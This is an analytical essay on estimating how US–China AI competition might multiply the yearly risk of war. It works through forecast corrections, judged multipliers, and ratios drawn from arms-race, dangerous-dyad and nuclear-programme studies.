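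A single outcome can't settle whether a forecast of 15% was right. If peace lasts until 2035, a forecaster who gave war a 5% chance will have assigned 95% to what happened, and one who gave it 15% will have assigned 85%, so the outcome would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. Scoring distant forecasts also takes decades. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses judgements collected in 1988 and 1997 and was written up in 2022 and 2023. It studies slow changes, which may be easier to foresee than the outbreak of a war.

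Forecasters can read world politics correctly and still be wrong because of how a question defines its terms. *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* (Matthew_Barnett, 2020) defined great powers as the ten largest military spenders, and in March 2023 its median forecast was 2048. It resolved in April 2024, probably because wartime spending had put Ukraine in the top ten, so its war with Russia counted as a "great power" war. That result is not a reason to revise the chance of a US–China war.

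Public predictions by officials are harder to score. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists several. Admiral Mike Gilday said in 2022 that the window for an invasion could open that year or the next. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, warned in 2021 of an invasion within two years and repeated the two-year warning in 2023. Those dates have passed, but a claim that something "could" happen isn't disproved when it doesn't happen. Yan graded his own predictions and reports 82.3% accuracy, but that is weak evidence about his forecast of war unless we know how hard the predictions were.

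The record therefore supports using crowd forecasts as rough estimates, with an error of at least a factor of two in either direction. It does not show that people can distinguish a 1% annual risk from a 2% one.

### Removing AI from the forecast

A forecaster who expects AI competition to raise the risk of war has already included that increase in the forecast. Multiplying the forecast by the AI factor M would count the increase twice.

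The correction needs an assumption about what forecasters had in mind. Suppose they put a weight q on a future in which AI competition multiplies the hazard by M, and the remaining weight, 1 − q, on a future in which AI makes no difference. If B is the baseline hazard without AI, the forecast hazard F is the average of the two futures:

F = (1 − q) × B + q × M × B = B × (1 + q(M − 1))

Solving for the baseline gives:

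B = F / (1 + q(M − 1))

The June 2023 forecast is F = 1.6% a year. With q = 0.5 and M = 3, the divisor is 2, so the baseline B is 0.8% a year. In a world with the AI competition, the hazard is three times that, or 2.4% a year. Multiplying the forecast by 3 would give 4.8%. Over ten years, the corrected hazard implies a 21% chance of war and the uncorrected one 38%. The November 2025 forecast of 1.8% gives a baseline of 0.9% and a corrected hazard of 2.7%.

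Averaging hazards this way is accurate only when they are small. It introduces little error here, since averaging the cumulative probabilities to 2035 instead gives a baseline just over 0.8%.

The correction matters most when M is large. The table shows the hazard in a world with AI competition, starting from a forecast of 1.6% a year.

| Weight forecasters gave to AI (q) | M = 3 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|
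| 0 | 4.8% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| 0.75 | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

With q at 0.5, more than tripling M adds only half a percentage point to the corrected hazard. The hazard cannot exceed F/q, here 3.2%, however large M gets. Forecasters who took a very dangerous AI future seriously and still arrived at 1.6% must have thought the risk was low if that future didn't happen.

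The 2.4% applies only if the AI competition is certain to happen. Someone who gives it the same 50% chance as the forecasters should average 0.8% and 2.4%, which gives the original 1.6%. Adjusting a forecast for AI therefore makes sense only for someone who disagrees with the forecasters about AI. If that person thinks the competition is 80% likely, the hazard is 0.8% × (1 + 0.8 × 2), or about 2.1%.

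The disagreement could also be about M. If the forecasters assumed a multiplier of only 1.5, with q still at 0.5, the baseline would be 1.6% / 1.25, or 1.28%. Someone who thinks M is 3 would then get 3.8%. The formula also works for an M below 1, in which case removing AI's effect raises the baseline.

Nobody has measured q, and the evidence is mixed. On the Metaculus question about invading Taiwan, the three factors with the most votes were new Chinese landing barges, Xi Jinping's re-election as party leader and Taiwan's domestic politics. None of these concerns AI, which suggests a low q, although forecasters may consider factors they don't list. The Atlantic Council's respondents probably gave AI more weight. According to IFLScience's *450 experts predict what the world will be like in 2036*, 58% of them expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds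 people at most cognitive tasks, by 2036. But 56% expected AI's overall effect to be positive, so some of them may have lowered their estimate of war because of AI.

The value of q should also depend on the period of the forecast, because AI has little time to shift the balance of power by 2027 but a great deal by 2050.

### What conditional forecasts could show

Forecasters could remove the need to guess q by estimating the chance of war twice, once assuming rapid AI progress and once assuming slow progress. If they gave 21% and 8% over ten years, the hazards would be about 2.4% and 0.8% a year, a ratio of just under 3. This ratio compares rapid with slow progress, so it would understate or overstate M if slow progress also affects the risk of war.

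As in the Metaculus experiment on cruise missiles, tense relations could produce a ratio above 1 without AI causing war. In an invented example where AI has no effect on war, US–China relations are equally likely to be tense or calm. If they are tense, the chance of war is 25%, and the chance of rapid AI progress is 70% because both governments spend heavily on it. If they are calm, the chances are 5% and 30%. An accurate forecaster would then give 19% for war if progress is rapid and 11% if it is slow. The ratio of 1.7 would arise only because tension makes both war and rapid progress more likely.

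War can also change the course of AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that sanctions following a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. They also expect the odds of war to rise substantially if AGI arrives, since a country that falls behind may attack. Traders on Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?*, a small play-money market, gave an 18% chance that a war over Taiwan would speed up AI development.

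This second problem can make a harmless technology look protective. Suppose again that AI has no effect on war, and that the chance of war before 2035 is 15%. Rapid AI progress has a 50% chance if peace lasts and a 20% chance if war disrupts the supply of chips. The chance of war is then 7% if progress is rapid and 22% if it is slow. A careless reader would conclude that rapid AI progress cuts the risk of war by about 70%.

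The two pairs of Metaculus questions that will_aldred set up for a US–China war concern American nuclear policy rather than AI. One is the small cruise-missile experiment. In the other, 22 people estimated the chance of war before 2035 depending on whether the United States says it will use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan. As of November 2025, will_aldred had forecasts of 5% if it says so and 4.9% if it does not, which would imply a multiplier of 1.02.

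Both conditional forecasts are far below the 15% that Metaculus showed for the same war in the same month. A consistent forecaster could not give all three numbers, because one of the two conditions must hold, so the overall probability has to lie between the two conditional ones. Some of the 22 forecasters may have left old forecasts in place, or they may be less worried than the 575 who answered the main question. A pair of conditional questions about AI would be hard to interpret for the same reason, unless the same people also gave an overall forecast at the same time.

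Forecasters could avoid some of the causal problems by considering AI progress in one period and war in a later one, because a later war cannot slow earlier progress. They might estimate the chance of war from 2029 to 2034 if AI progress is rapid through the end of 2028, and again if it is slow, assuming in both cases that no war starts before 2029. Making both estimates separately for a tense relationship and a calm one would remove much of the effect of tension from the ratio of the rapid-progress estimate to the slow-progress one.

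## Multipliers set by judgement

After choosing a baseline, a forecaster still needs a value for the AI multiplier, M. Most writers on AI and war describe the effect only in words. Clare's study for 80,000 Hours, for instance, describes the world as "quite a bit more dangerous" when relations between great powers are tense. There appears to be no published AI multiplier for a US–China war. One reason may be that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of military crises involving AI, as the Washington think tank Brookings notes.

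### Ten times higher or ten times lower

The most explicit number comes from a 2024 essay, *AI takeoff and nuclear war*. An AI takeoff is a period in which AI automates scientific research, making technology advance much faster. The essay supposes that someone who knew nothing else about such a period might think it as likely to divide the risk of nuclear war or another all-out global conflict by ten as to multiply it by ten. Such a conflict is larger and rarer than a US–China war with 1,000 deaths, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

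If the AI multiplier M is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, its geometric mean (the square root of the product of the two values) is 1, which suggests that AI makes no difference on balance. Its arithmetic mean (half their sum) is 5.05, which suggests that AI makes war five times as likely. With a baseline hazard of 1% a year, the chance of war over ten years is 1% if M is 0.1 and 63% if M is 10, so the overall probability is the average of the two, 32%. Setting M to the geometric mean gives 9.5% instead of 32%, and setting it to the arithmetic mean gives 40%.

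The risk more than triples because a tenfold cut removes only 8.5 percentage points, while a tenfold rise adds 54. According to the essay, the yearly risk already seems fairly low, so there is much less to gain from a large fall than to lose from a large rise. A forecaster choosing between these two multipliers would have to be 86% confident in the lower one for the ten-year risk to stay at 9.5%.

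M compares the risk of war in a world with AI competition to the risk in a world without it. Swapping the two worlds turns M into 1/M, so someone with no idea which world is more dangerous has no reason to think an M of 10 is more likely than an M of 0.1. This is a reasonable argument for treating a rise and a fall as equally likely, but it does not establish how far M might be from 1, and the estimated risk depends heavily on that distance. The table uses the same baseline of 1% a year.

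| Two equally likely values of M | Arithmetic mean | Chance of war in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or 2 | 1.25 | 12% |
| 1/3 or 3 | 1.67 | 15% |
| 1/5 or 5 | 2.6 | 21% |
| 1/10 or 10 | 5.05 | 32% |
| 1/100 or 100 | 50 | 50% |

Someone who knew even less about AI would presumably choose a wider range. But as the range widens, the chance of war approaches 50% for any baseline and any period, which is a very strong claim about war to base on knowing nothing about AI.

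The supposition also leaves out all values between 0.1 and 10, including those near 1, which would mean AI hardly matters. If M is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10, the chance of war in ten years is 25%. If M instead follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1 and with 90% of its weight between 0.1 and 10, the chance is about 17%. The curve describes ignorance better than only two extreme values do, and it still nearly doubles the baseline risk. A forecaster who is unsure about M should therefore give a probability somewhat above the baseline, but 32% is too high unless there is a reason to expect an extreme effect.

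Uncertainty about M also has a smaller effect over longer periods. If M is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10, the average risk is 4.8 times the baseline risk over one year, 3.4 times over ten years and 1.9 times over thirty. The effect shrinks partly because no probability can exceed 100%, and partly because peace is evidence about M, as it was about constant risk and durable peace in Clare's calculation. Ten years without a war would lower the probability that M is 10 from 50% to 27%.

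*AI takeoff and nuclear war* reviews the reasons states fight, and its author expects the risk to rise, mainly because rapid change would weaken the threats and promises that now keep the peace and make it easier for leaders to misjudge their position. AI could also help states inspect each other's weapons and negotiate, but the author expects the dangers to arrive before these tools are good and trusted enough to help.

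A later fall in risk cannot cancel an earlier rise. If the multiplier M is 3 for five years and 1/3 for the next five, its geometric mean is 1, but the chance of war over the decade is 15%.

Other writers put more weight on the calming effects. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years*, R. David Edelman presents AI as an unexpected source of risk reduction and takes hope from an episode involving the fear that AI could start a nuclear war by accident. Arguments like these can shift the weights on high and low values of M, but they include no estimate of how much.

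### The ratio implied by Clare's forecast

Clare's overall forecast of about one in three by 2050 is higher than the 22% he gets from past wars, or the 19% that a constant hazard would give. Dividing the hazard behind the one-in-three forecast by the hazard behind each of these base rates gives a ratio:

−ln(1 − 1/3) / −ln(1 − 0.22) = 0.405 / 0.248 = 1.6

Using 19% instead of 22% gives a ratio of 1.9. A footnote in the study gives the forecast more precisely as about 30%, which lowers the range to 1.4–1.7.

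Clare does not attribute the gap to AI, so this ratio is not his AI multiplier. Some of the gap probably comes from different definitions of war. The base rate counts only general wars, while the forecast covers any war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year that has the United States, China, Russia or India on each side. More wars meet the forecast's definition, so the forecast should be higher even if AI has no effect. If the definition alone raised the hazard by half, a ratio of 1.6 to 1.9 would leave a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3 for everything else. The AI effect could also be larger than 1.9, since Clare may have adjusted the risk downwards for other reasons.

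The study's history offers a rough test, because 80,000 Hours added AI to its reasons for concern after Clare had published his forecast. In his 2023 summary of the original, *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights*, he based the one-in-three figure on the long record of war, past close calls, diplomatic disputes, forecasts and statistical models. By December 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Great power war* also said that AI could change the balance of power in ways that raise the risk, and it had a section on the race for AI. The forecast was still one in three, as it is in the current version.

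This doesn't show that Clare thinks M is 1. His 2023 summary also gave a range of 30–40% for a war before 2050, and the top of that range implies a hazard 1.4 times as high as the bottom, so rounding could hide an AI effect of that size. The deadline was also closer, and the same probability spread over 24 years instead of 27 implies a yearly hazard about 12% higher, whether or not anyone intended the change. Clare may also have been considering AI from the start, since the 2023 summary already recommended work on making military AI safer.

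Clare also considers anything from 10% to 50% a reasonable probability for a great-power war in the coming decades. If that means before 2050, the implied ratio to the base rate ranges from 0.4 to 3.3. His forecast is therefore compatible with AI lowering the risk, leaving it unchanged or tripling it.

### A multiplier for smaller wars

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, put a multiplier into a formula. They ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts below the great-power level make a great-power war more likely as AI advances. Their "Model B" covers the indirect effect of all these smaller wars together:

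chance of great-power war = instability effect × baseline crisis rate × escalation rate

The baseline crisis rate is how often great powers get into a crisis with each other, and the escalation rate is the share of those crises that become wars. For illustration, if there is a crisis every five years on average and 5% of crises become wars, the hazard is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1% a year. The instability effect multiplies this hazard. A value of 1 means that smaller wars make no difference, and 1.5 would raise the hazard to 1.5% a year.

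The instability effect measures how smaller wars affect relations between great powers, so only AI's change to that effect belongs in M. If smaller wars multiply the risk by 1.5 without AI and by 1.8 with it, then M is 1.8/1.5, or 1.2. A forecaster who used 1.8 as M would attribute to AI the effect that smaller wars have without it. The formula may also count some instability twice, because great powers had their past crises in a world already full of smaller wars, and a crisis rate taken from history includes some of their effect.

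Kempkey and colleagues describe two ways AI could raise the instability effect, one political and one military. Politically, fake video and cheap disinformation could make it harder for rival governments to trust what they see in a crisis, and inexpensive drones make it easier for a new foreign patron to replace an old one in a country at war. Militarily, armies test AI weapons in smaller wars, and rivals who see the weapons work may rush to match them. In Ukraine, for example, one system scans drone footage and flags roughly 12,000 Russian targets a week. The evidence that smaller wars speed up military AI is strong, but there is much weaker evidence that this makes a great-power war more likely. Kempkey and colleagues also note that cheap drones may favour the defender, which would make attacking less attractive.

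Kempkey and colleagues grade how likely the instability effect is to rise as AI capabilities advance. They call a rise "likely" through the political route and "somewhat likely" through the military one, and their near-term grades are generally a step lower. They stress that the grades express confidence in the direction of the change, not its size. If "likely" means a 65% chance of a rise and a 35% chance of no change, the same grade fits an average multiplier of 1.07 when the possible rise is 10%, and 3.6 when the effect could become five times as large. The researchers think the increase in great-power risk could be small, and they decline to estimate the total risk of great-power war.

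Their other formula, Model A, is more useful for finding where a large M could come from. It multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chance that great powers back opposing sides, the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to calm the situation fail. The last factor can change a great deal. If leaders defuse 99% of these confrontations, a fall to 98% doubles the chance of war. A modest loss of control in crises could therefore produce an M of 2 even if crises became no more frequent.

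The higher a probability already is, the less AI can multiply it. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study by Paul Huth of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. In 41.4% of them, the adversary escalated anyway. Since that share cannot exceed 100%, AI could multiply it by 2.4 at most.

None of the dozens of proxy conflicts fought during the Cold War led to a direct war between the superpowers, and the paper infers from this that leaders were good at defusing them. The record is worse for the United States and China, because the Korean War began as a civil conflict and drew them both in. A forecaster who counts Korea should assume a lower success rate for these two countries, which means AI could multiply the failures by less. If leaders defuse only 90% of confrontations, a one-point fall in that rate raises the risk by 10%.

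### What a given M does to the forecast

Even without an agreed value for M, readers can see which disagreements matter. The table gives the chance of war over ten years for several combinations of baseline and multiplier, assuming M multiplies the hazard throughout the decade.

| Baseline hazard per year | No AI effect | M = 1.5 | M = 3 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 7% | 14% | 39% |
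| 1% | 10% | 14% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 26% | 45% | 86% |

The forecast depends only on the product of the baseline and the AI multiplier, M, so people with very different views can reach the same forecast. Someone who thinks the baseline is 1% a year and AI raises it by half gets 1.5% a year, or about 14% over ten years. Someone who thinks the baseline is 0.5% and AI triples it gets the same result. They would disagree about policy, since the second person expects much more from an agreement to slow the AI race.

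At M = 1.5, AI matters less than the choice of baseline, because doubling the baseline raises the risk more than AI does. At M = 10, AI dominates, and even the lowest baseline in the table gives a 39% chance of war. Tenfold increases do appear in estimates of war risk. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), a personal compilation, lists American estimates of the chance of nuclear war as about 1% in an ordinary year and 10% in a dangerous one. But a tenfold increase is much easier to believe for one tense year than for a decade.

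The length of the dangerous period can matter as much as the size of the multiplier, M. Suppose the baseline is 1% a year and AI competition multiplies the hazard by 5, but only in the last five of the next twenty years. The yearly hazards add up to 15 × 1% + 5 × 5%, or 0.40, which gives a 33% chance of war over the twenty years. If M = 5 applied from the start, the chance would be 63%, and with no AI effect it would be 18%.

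| When M = 5 begins | Chance of war in twenty years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 63% |
| After 5 years | 55% |
| After 10 years | 45% |
| After 15 years | 33% |
| Never | 18% |

A multiplier for the whole period is therefore a different quantity from a multiplier for the years of intense competition. If the competition lasts for a fraction f of the period, the average multiplier is:

average M = 1 + f × (M − 1)

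With M = 5 and f = 1/4, the average is 2. Two forecasters could therefore be describing the same future if one said that AI doubles the risk over twenty years and the other said that it makes war five times as likely once the competition becomes intense. The formula can also give M from the average. If all of Clare's ratio of 1.6 to 1.9 came from AI, and AI mattered only in the last ten of his 27 years, M in those years would be between about 2.7 and 3.5.

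### Anchoring and how to ask for M

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to stay close to the first number they see, even if that number tells them little. It is a particular problem for M because forecasters have so little evidence with which to correct their starting point. The most likely anchor is 10, which appears in the takeoff essay, in 80,000 Hours' guess about nuclear deterrence and in the comparison of ordinary and dangerous years, each time as a round number that means little more than "a lot". A forecaster who adjusts down from 10 might stop at 5, while one who adjusts up from 1 might stop at 1.5. With a baseline of 1% a year, their estimates of the ten-year risk would be 39% and 14%, even if both had read the same arguments.

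Survey organisers could measure this effect by asking half the participants whether M is above or below 2 and the other half whether it is above or below 10, then asking everyone for a best estimate. If the second group's estimates were much higher, the answers would mostly reflect the number in the question.

Asking for extremes before a best estimate should also help. A forecaster might think there is a 5% chance that M is below 0.5 and a 5% chance that it is above 8. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale that fits those limits is centred on 2. With a baseline of 1% a year, it gives a 22% chance of war over ten years, compared with 18% if M is exactly 2. The limits are easier to challenge than a single number, because the forecaster can describe a world in which M would be 8 and others can judge whether it is believable.

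Another check is to compare the multiplier with a pair of conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says that AI competition makes war five times as likely, but also puts the ten-year risk at 8% without the competition and 20% with it. Those probabilities imply an M of 2.7, not 5. The forecaster has to change one of the three numbers, and deciding which one helps clarify what they meant by "five times".

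When people give different multipliers, the estimate depends on how those values are combined. If one expert says 1 and another says 10, the geometric mean is 3.2, which gives a 27% chance of war over ten years on the 1% baseline. Averaging the probabilities implied by the two multipliers gives 36%. The geometric mean makes sense if both experts are making noisy guesses at the same moderate effect. Averaging the probabilities is better if they disagree about what kind of future is coming, so that one is roughly right and the other is wrong. The debate about AI seems closer to the second case, since some people expect an ordinary technology and others expect a sudden shift in power.

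Anyone who publishes an M set by judgement should explain how they chose it. 80,000 Hours warns against relying on an expert survey that gave a median estimate of 10% for a US–China conflict within 20 years. The survey's report left out who the 50 experts were, how well they had forecast in the past, how the organisers collected the answers, how widely the answers varied, and what would count as a conflict. A published M should come with the same details, along with the baseline it applies to, the years it covers, and how much AI risk the baseline already includes.

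The best way to defend a judged M is to break it into parts that people can check before a war happens. In the simplest version, M is the factor by which AI raises the number of crises, multiplied by the factor by which it raises the chance that a crisis becomes a war. An M of 2 could mean 40% more crises, each about 40% more likely to end in war. An M of 10 would need something like three times as many crises, each more than three times as likely to end in war. Many people who would accept "ten times" on its own might not accept both of those increases.

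Crises are also common enough to count, but even a decade of counting might not show whether AI had changed their rate. If the United States and China have had a serious crisis every five years on average, a forecaster who expects AI to double the rate would predict four in a decade instead of two. But even at the old rate, there would be about a 14% chance of four or more.

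## What past arms races and power shifts suggest about the multiplier's size

Instead of guessing M, a forecaster could take a number from past conflicts. Political scientists have compared how often states fight with and without an arms race, a shared border or a nuclear programme, and many of these comparisons yield a ratio that looks like a multiplier. The ratios range from about 2 to 300, mainly because they measure different things.

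### Arms races and escalation

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers to see which became all-out wars. He fitted a curve to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was rising before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' rates. He intended a high product to show that both were arming quickly at once. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race (82%) and 3 of the 71 without one (4%), so disputes with an arms race led to war at about 19 times the rate of the others.

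If M were 19 and the baseline hazard were 1% a year, the chance of war over ten years would be 85%. But Wallace compared the chances that a dispute becomes a war, while M multiplies the yearly risk of war, which also depends on how often disputes occur. If arms races halved the number of disputes, Wallace's ratio would imply an M of about 10, and if they doubled it, an M of about 39.

Erich Weede published a critique of Wallace's work in 1980, and others followed, including Paul Diehl in 1983. Miller (2025), a political scientist who uses the debate to teach statistics, lists the recurring complaints. Wallace never released his arms-race measure, and nobody could replicate it. His index could give a high score when only one side was arming. Because it multiplied the two countries' growth rates, 25% in one and 4% in the other scored the same as 10% in both. Most of his wars came from the two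 world wars, which he split into separate pairs of countries. He counted the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945 as a new case, although the Second World War was already under way.

Diehl changed the coding and found a much weaker link. About a quarter of the disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with about an eighth of the others. Only three of the arms-race disputes became wars, so the difference could easily be due to chance. About three-quarters of the wars in his data had no arms race before them.

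Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by testing several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The link between arms races and escalation to war was positive and statistically significant every time, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars changed little. In one test using Diehl's measure, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 17 of 204 without one.

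Miller adds a test on newer data covering 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals. He counts a confrontation as a war if fighting between the two rivals killed at least 1,000 people. By that definition, 20 of the 95 confrontations that followed a mutual build-up were wars (21%), compared with 180 of the other 2,229 (8%). He is still revising his measure of build-ups and warns against using it uncritically.

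| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one | Ratio | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 82% | 4% | 19 | 8 to 50 |
| Diehl | about a quarter | about one in eight | 1.9 | 0.7 to 5 |
| Sample | 26% | 8% | 3.2 | 1.9 to 5.4 |
| Miller | 21% | 8% | 2.6 | 1.8 to 3.7 |

The intervals, calculated from the published counts, treat every dispute as independent, so they are too narrow wherever one large war supplies many pairs. This affects Wallace's result most. A ratio of 2 or 3 is much easier to defend than one of 19.

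Even Sample's 3.2 is too large to apply to a baseline drawn from past wars, because that baseline already averages over periods with and without arms races. The 3.2 compares disputes with an arms race to disputes without one, which became wars 8% of the time. Across all her disputes the rate was 12%, and the arms-race rate is only 2.2 times that.

### Hostility, and disputes that never start

Hostile states are more likely both to arm and to fight, so arms races would often precede wars even if they never caused one. The invented example below has 1,000 disputes. With or without an arms race, 40% of disputes between bitter enemies become wars, and 4% of those between milder rivals do.

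| | Disputes after an arms race | Wars | Disputes without one | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter enemies | 150 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Milder rivals | 75 | 3 | 675 | 27 |
| All | 225 | 63 | 775 | 67 |

In the example, war follows 28% of the disputes with an arms race and 9% of those without, a ratio of 3.2. That matches Sample's figure, even though arms races here have no effect on whether war follows. A third factor, hostility, makes both arms races and war more likely, a problem statisticians call confounding.

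Wallace allowed for this possibility, concluding that arms races are at least an early warning of escalation and may also help cause it. After Sample's article appeared, Crescenzi and Diehl argued in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998) that researchers still had to establish whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Miller's data offer a partial check because they cover only pairs that were already strategic rivals, and the ratio is still 2.6. But some rivals are more hostile than others, so hostility could still explain part of the link.

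Rasler and Thompson (2001), in *Rivalries and the Democratic Peace in the Major Power Subsystem*, found that rivalry predicted conflict between major powers from 1816 to 1992 better than democracy did, although its advantage shrank over time. The United States and China are rivals, so a baseline estimated for that pair should already include the effect of rivalry.

Researchers usually address confounding by comparing pairs of states that are equally hostile. Ray (2005), in *Constructing Multivariate Analyses (of Dangerous Dyads)*, warns that they should hold constant only factors that came before the suspected cause. If an arms race makes two states more hostile and the hostility leads to war, comparing equally hostile pairs omits that part of the arms race's effect. Similarly, a study of AI that held US–China tension constant would miss any risk that AI adds by raising tension.

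Studies that begin with disputes have another weakness, because an arms race may change which disputes happen. Suppose a group of states has 100 disputes without an arms race, and eight become wars. If an arms race deterred 70 of the less serious disputes and left the eight wars, the share that escalates would rise from 8% to 27%, a ratio of 3.3. But war would be as common as before, so M would be 1.

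Some evidence supports this pattern. According to Ray, the political scientist Stuart Bremer found in 1993 that pairs of heavily militarised states had fewer disputes than other pairs, but no clear difference in wars. The escalation ratio instead understates M if an arms race causes more disputes as well as making each one more dangerous.

### Bremer's dangerous pairs

Researchers can avoid starting from disputes by comparing how often pairs of states go to war at all. Bremer (1992), in *Dangerous Dyads*, did this for all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965, using seven characteristics such as distance, wealth and alliances. A model of this kind is close to the calculation with M, because each characteristic scales the chance of war by its own factor:

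chance of war = baseline × factor for borders × factor for alliances × ...

Bremer reports that a shared border was the most dangerous condition. The others, in descending order, were no alliance, no advanced economy, no democracy, no overwhelming difference in power, and the presence of a major power.

Some ratios from this line of research are very large. Ray notes that Bremer (1993) found pairs of states were almost 50 times as likely to start a war if they were not both democracies. Bremer also found that two economically developed states were about a fifth as likely to start one as other pairs. Reed (2010) cites an estimate that war is 300 times more likely between states that share a border than between states that do not.

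A ratio can reach 300 only if the safer group is extremely safe. Most pairs of distant states have little to fight about and no means of reaching each other. If such a pair had a one in 100,000 chance of war each year, neighbours with 300 times the risk would have a 0.3% chance. That is less than half the 0.65% a year that the direct count gives for the United States and China when the Korean War is left out. The ratio of 50 is likewise large because democracies rarely fight each other. Multiplying the 0.65% by 50 would give a 96% chance of war within ten years, but this would count the same effect twice, because the baseline already describes a pair with only one democracy.

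The factors also change depending on which other variables are in the model. Ray compares Bremer's results and finds that democracy ranked fifth in importance when Bremer tested each characteristic separately, second when he combined them, and fourth after he revised the model. In 1993 Bremer added a variable for whether one state led the world, and democracy became the strongest predictor of war. Wealthy pairs of states looked more likely to fight in the separate tests and less likely in the combined ones. A forecaster therefore shouldn't multiply a factor of 50 from one model by a factor of 5 from another.

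Militarisation, meaning how heavily armed the two states are, is the characteristic closest to an arms race. Bremer expected it to matter, but in his first combined model it had no apparent effect on the outbreak of war. Buhaug later re-examined the model with newer data in *Dangerous Dyads Revisited* (2005), to test whether the results held after allowing for the similarity between consecutive years for the same pair of states.

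Bremer's ranking also suggests that if AI gave one country an overwhelming advantage, M would be below 1 once that advantage was secure. But he measured how unequal two states were, not how quickly the balance was changing, and Ray found Bremer's description of this effect hard to reconcile with his tables. Allison's list of rising powers can't supply a ratio because it has no comparison group of rivals whose relative power stayed stable.

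### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest record of states using force to stop a rival's technology concerns nuclear weapons. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The main predictors were past violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and divergent foreign policies. In 2020, Fox and colleagues re-ran the analysis with the original data and code and reproduced the estimate for past conflict.

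Actual attacks are few. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen since 1941, most of them during wars that had already begun. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Those attacks did not start the wars in which they took place. Only a handful came outside a war, including Israel's raids on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. (Fuhrmann was writing before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025.)

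Governments considered more strikes on nuclear programmes than they carried out. President Kennedy weighed using force against China's programme in the early 1960s, and the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, after China had the bomb. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on a Pakistani enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid could well have led to war.

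The United States and China fit all three predictors, since they fought in Korea, China is autocratic and their foreign policies diverge. But a ratio from this research would compare, for example, the chance of an attack between pairs of countries with and without a violent past, whereas M compares the risk of war with and without the technology. The corresponding ratio for attacks on nuclear programmes would require dividing by zero, because the chance of an attack is zero when there is no programme.

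An attack can also be too small to count as a war. According to Fuhrmann, Israel's 1981 raid killed 11 people, far below the threshold of 1,000 deaths.

Sobek, Foster and Robison's work is more useful for estimating M, because they look at how the risk of conflict changes as a nuclear weapons programme advances. They argue that a state's rivals have a reason to settle disputes by force before it finishes a bomb, and they find more militarised conflict as the state gets close. But they still count armed conflict of any size, and the states building the bomb did not yet have a nuclear deterrent.

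The evidence is less clear on whether fear of retaliation stops attacks. In an earlier version of their paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps say their results challenge the idea that it does. But their cases include strikes that governments only considered, so a strike that leaders planned and then dropped for fear of retaliation still counts. The data are therefore better evidence of what makes leaders consider an attack than of what holds them back. Fuhrmann himself says the United States did not bomb China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe.

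### Carrying a ratio over to two nuclear powers

Most of the disputes behind these ratios did not involve two nuclear-armed states, and nuclear powers have almost never fought each other on a large scale. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* points out that NATO and the Warsaw Pact still spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional war. Their long Cold War arms race did not end in war between them.

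Whether Sample's ratio applies to such a pair depends on how arms races raise the risk of war. In her data, 8% of disputes became wars without an arms race and 26% did with one. An arms race could therefore multiply the risk by 3.2 or add 18 percentage points to it, and the data fit both descriptions equally well. For a safer pair, such as two nuclear powers that would normally let 1% of their disputes become wars, multiplying gives 3.2% and adding gives 19%, so M would be either 3.2 or 19.

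The Cold War is evidence for multiplying the baseline risk of war rather than adding a fixed amount to it. Suppose the superpowers had ten serious disputes during their arms race, and each would have had a 1% chance of becoming a war without it. The chance that all ten ended peacefully would be 72% if the arms race multiplied the risk, but 12% if it added 18 percentage points to the risk of each dispute. Ten is only an illustrative number, but a larger one would favour multiplying even more. Peace during the Cold War is therefore compatible with an arms race that tripled a very small risk.

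Research on nuclear-armed pairs avoids part of the transfer problem but measures a different outcome. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) reports that moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one is associated with a 950% increase in the chance of a militarised dispute, or 10.5 times the original chance. The explanation is the "stability-instability paradox", the idea that states feel freer to clash on a small scale when neither expects the clash to turn nuclear.

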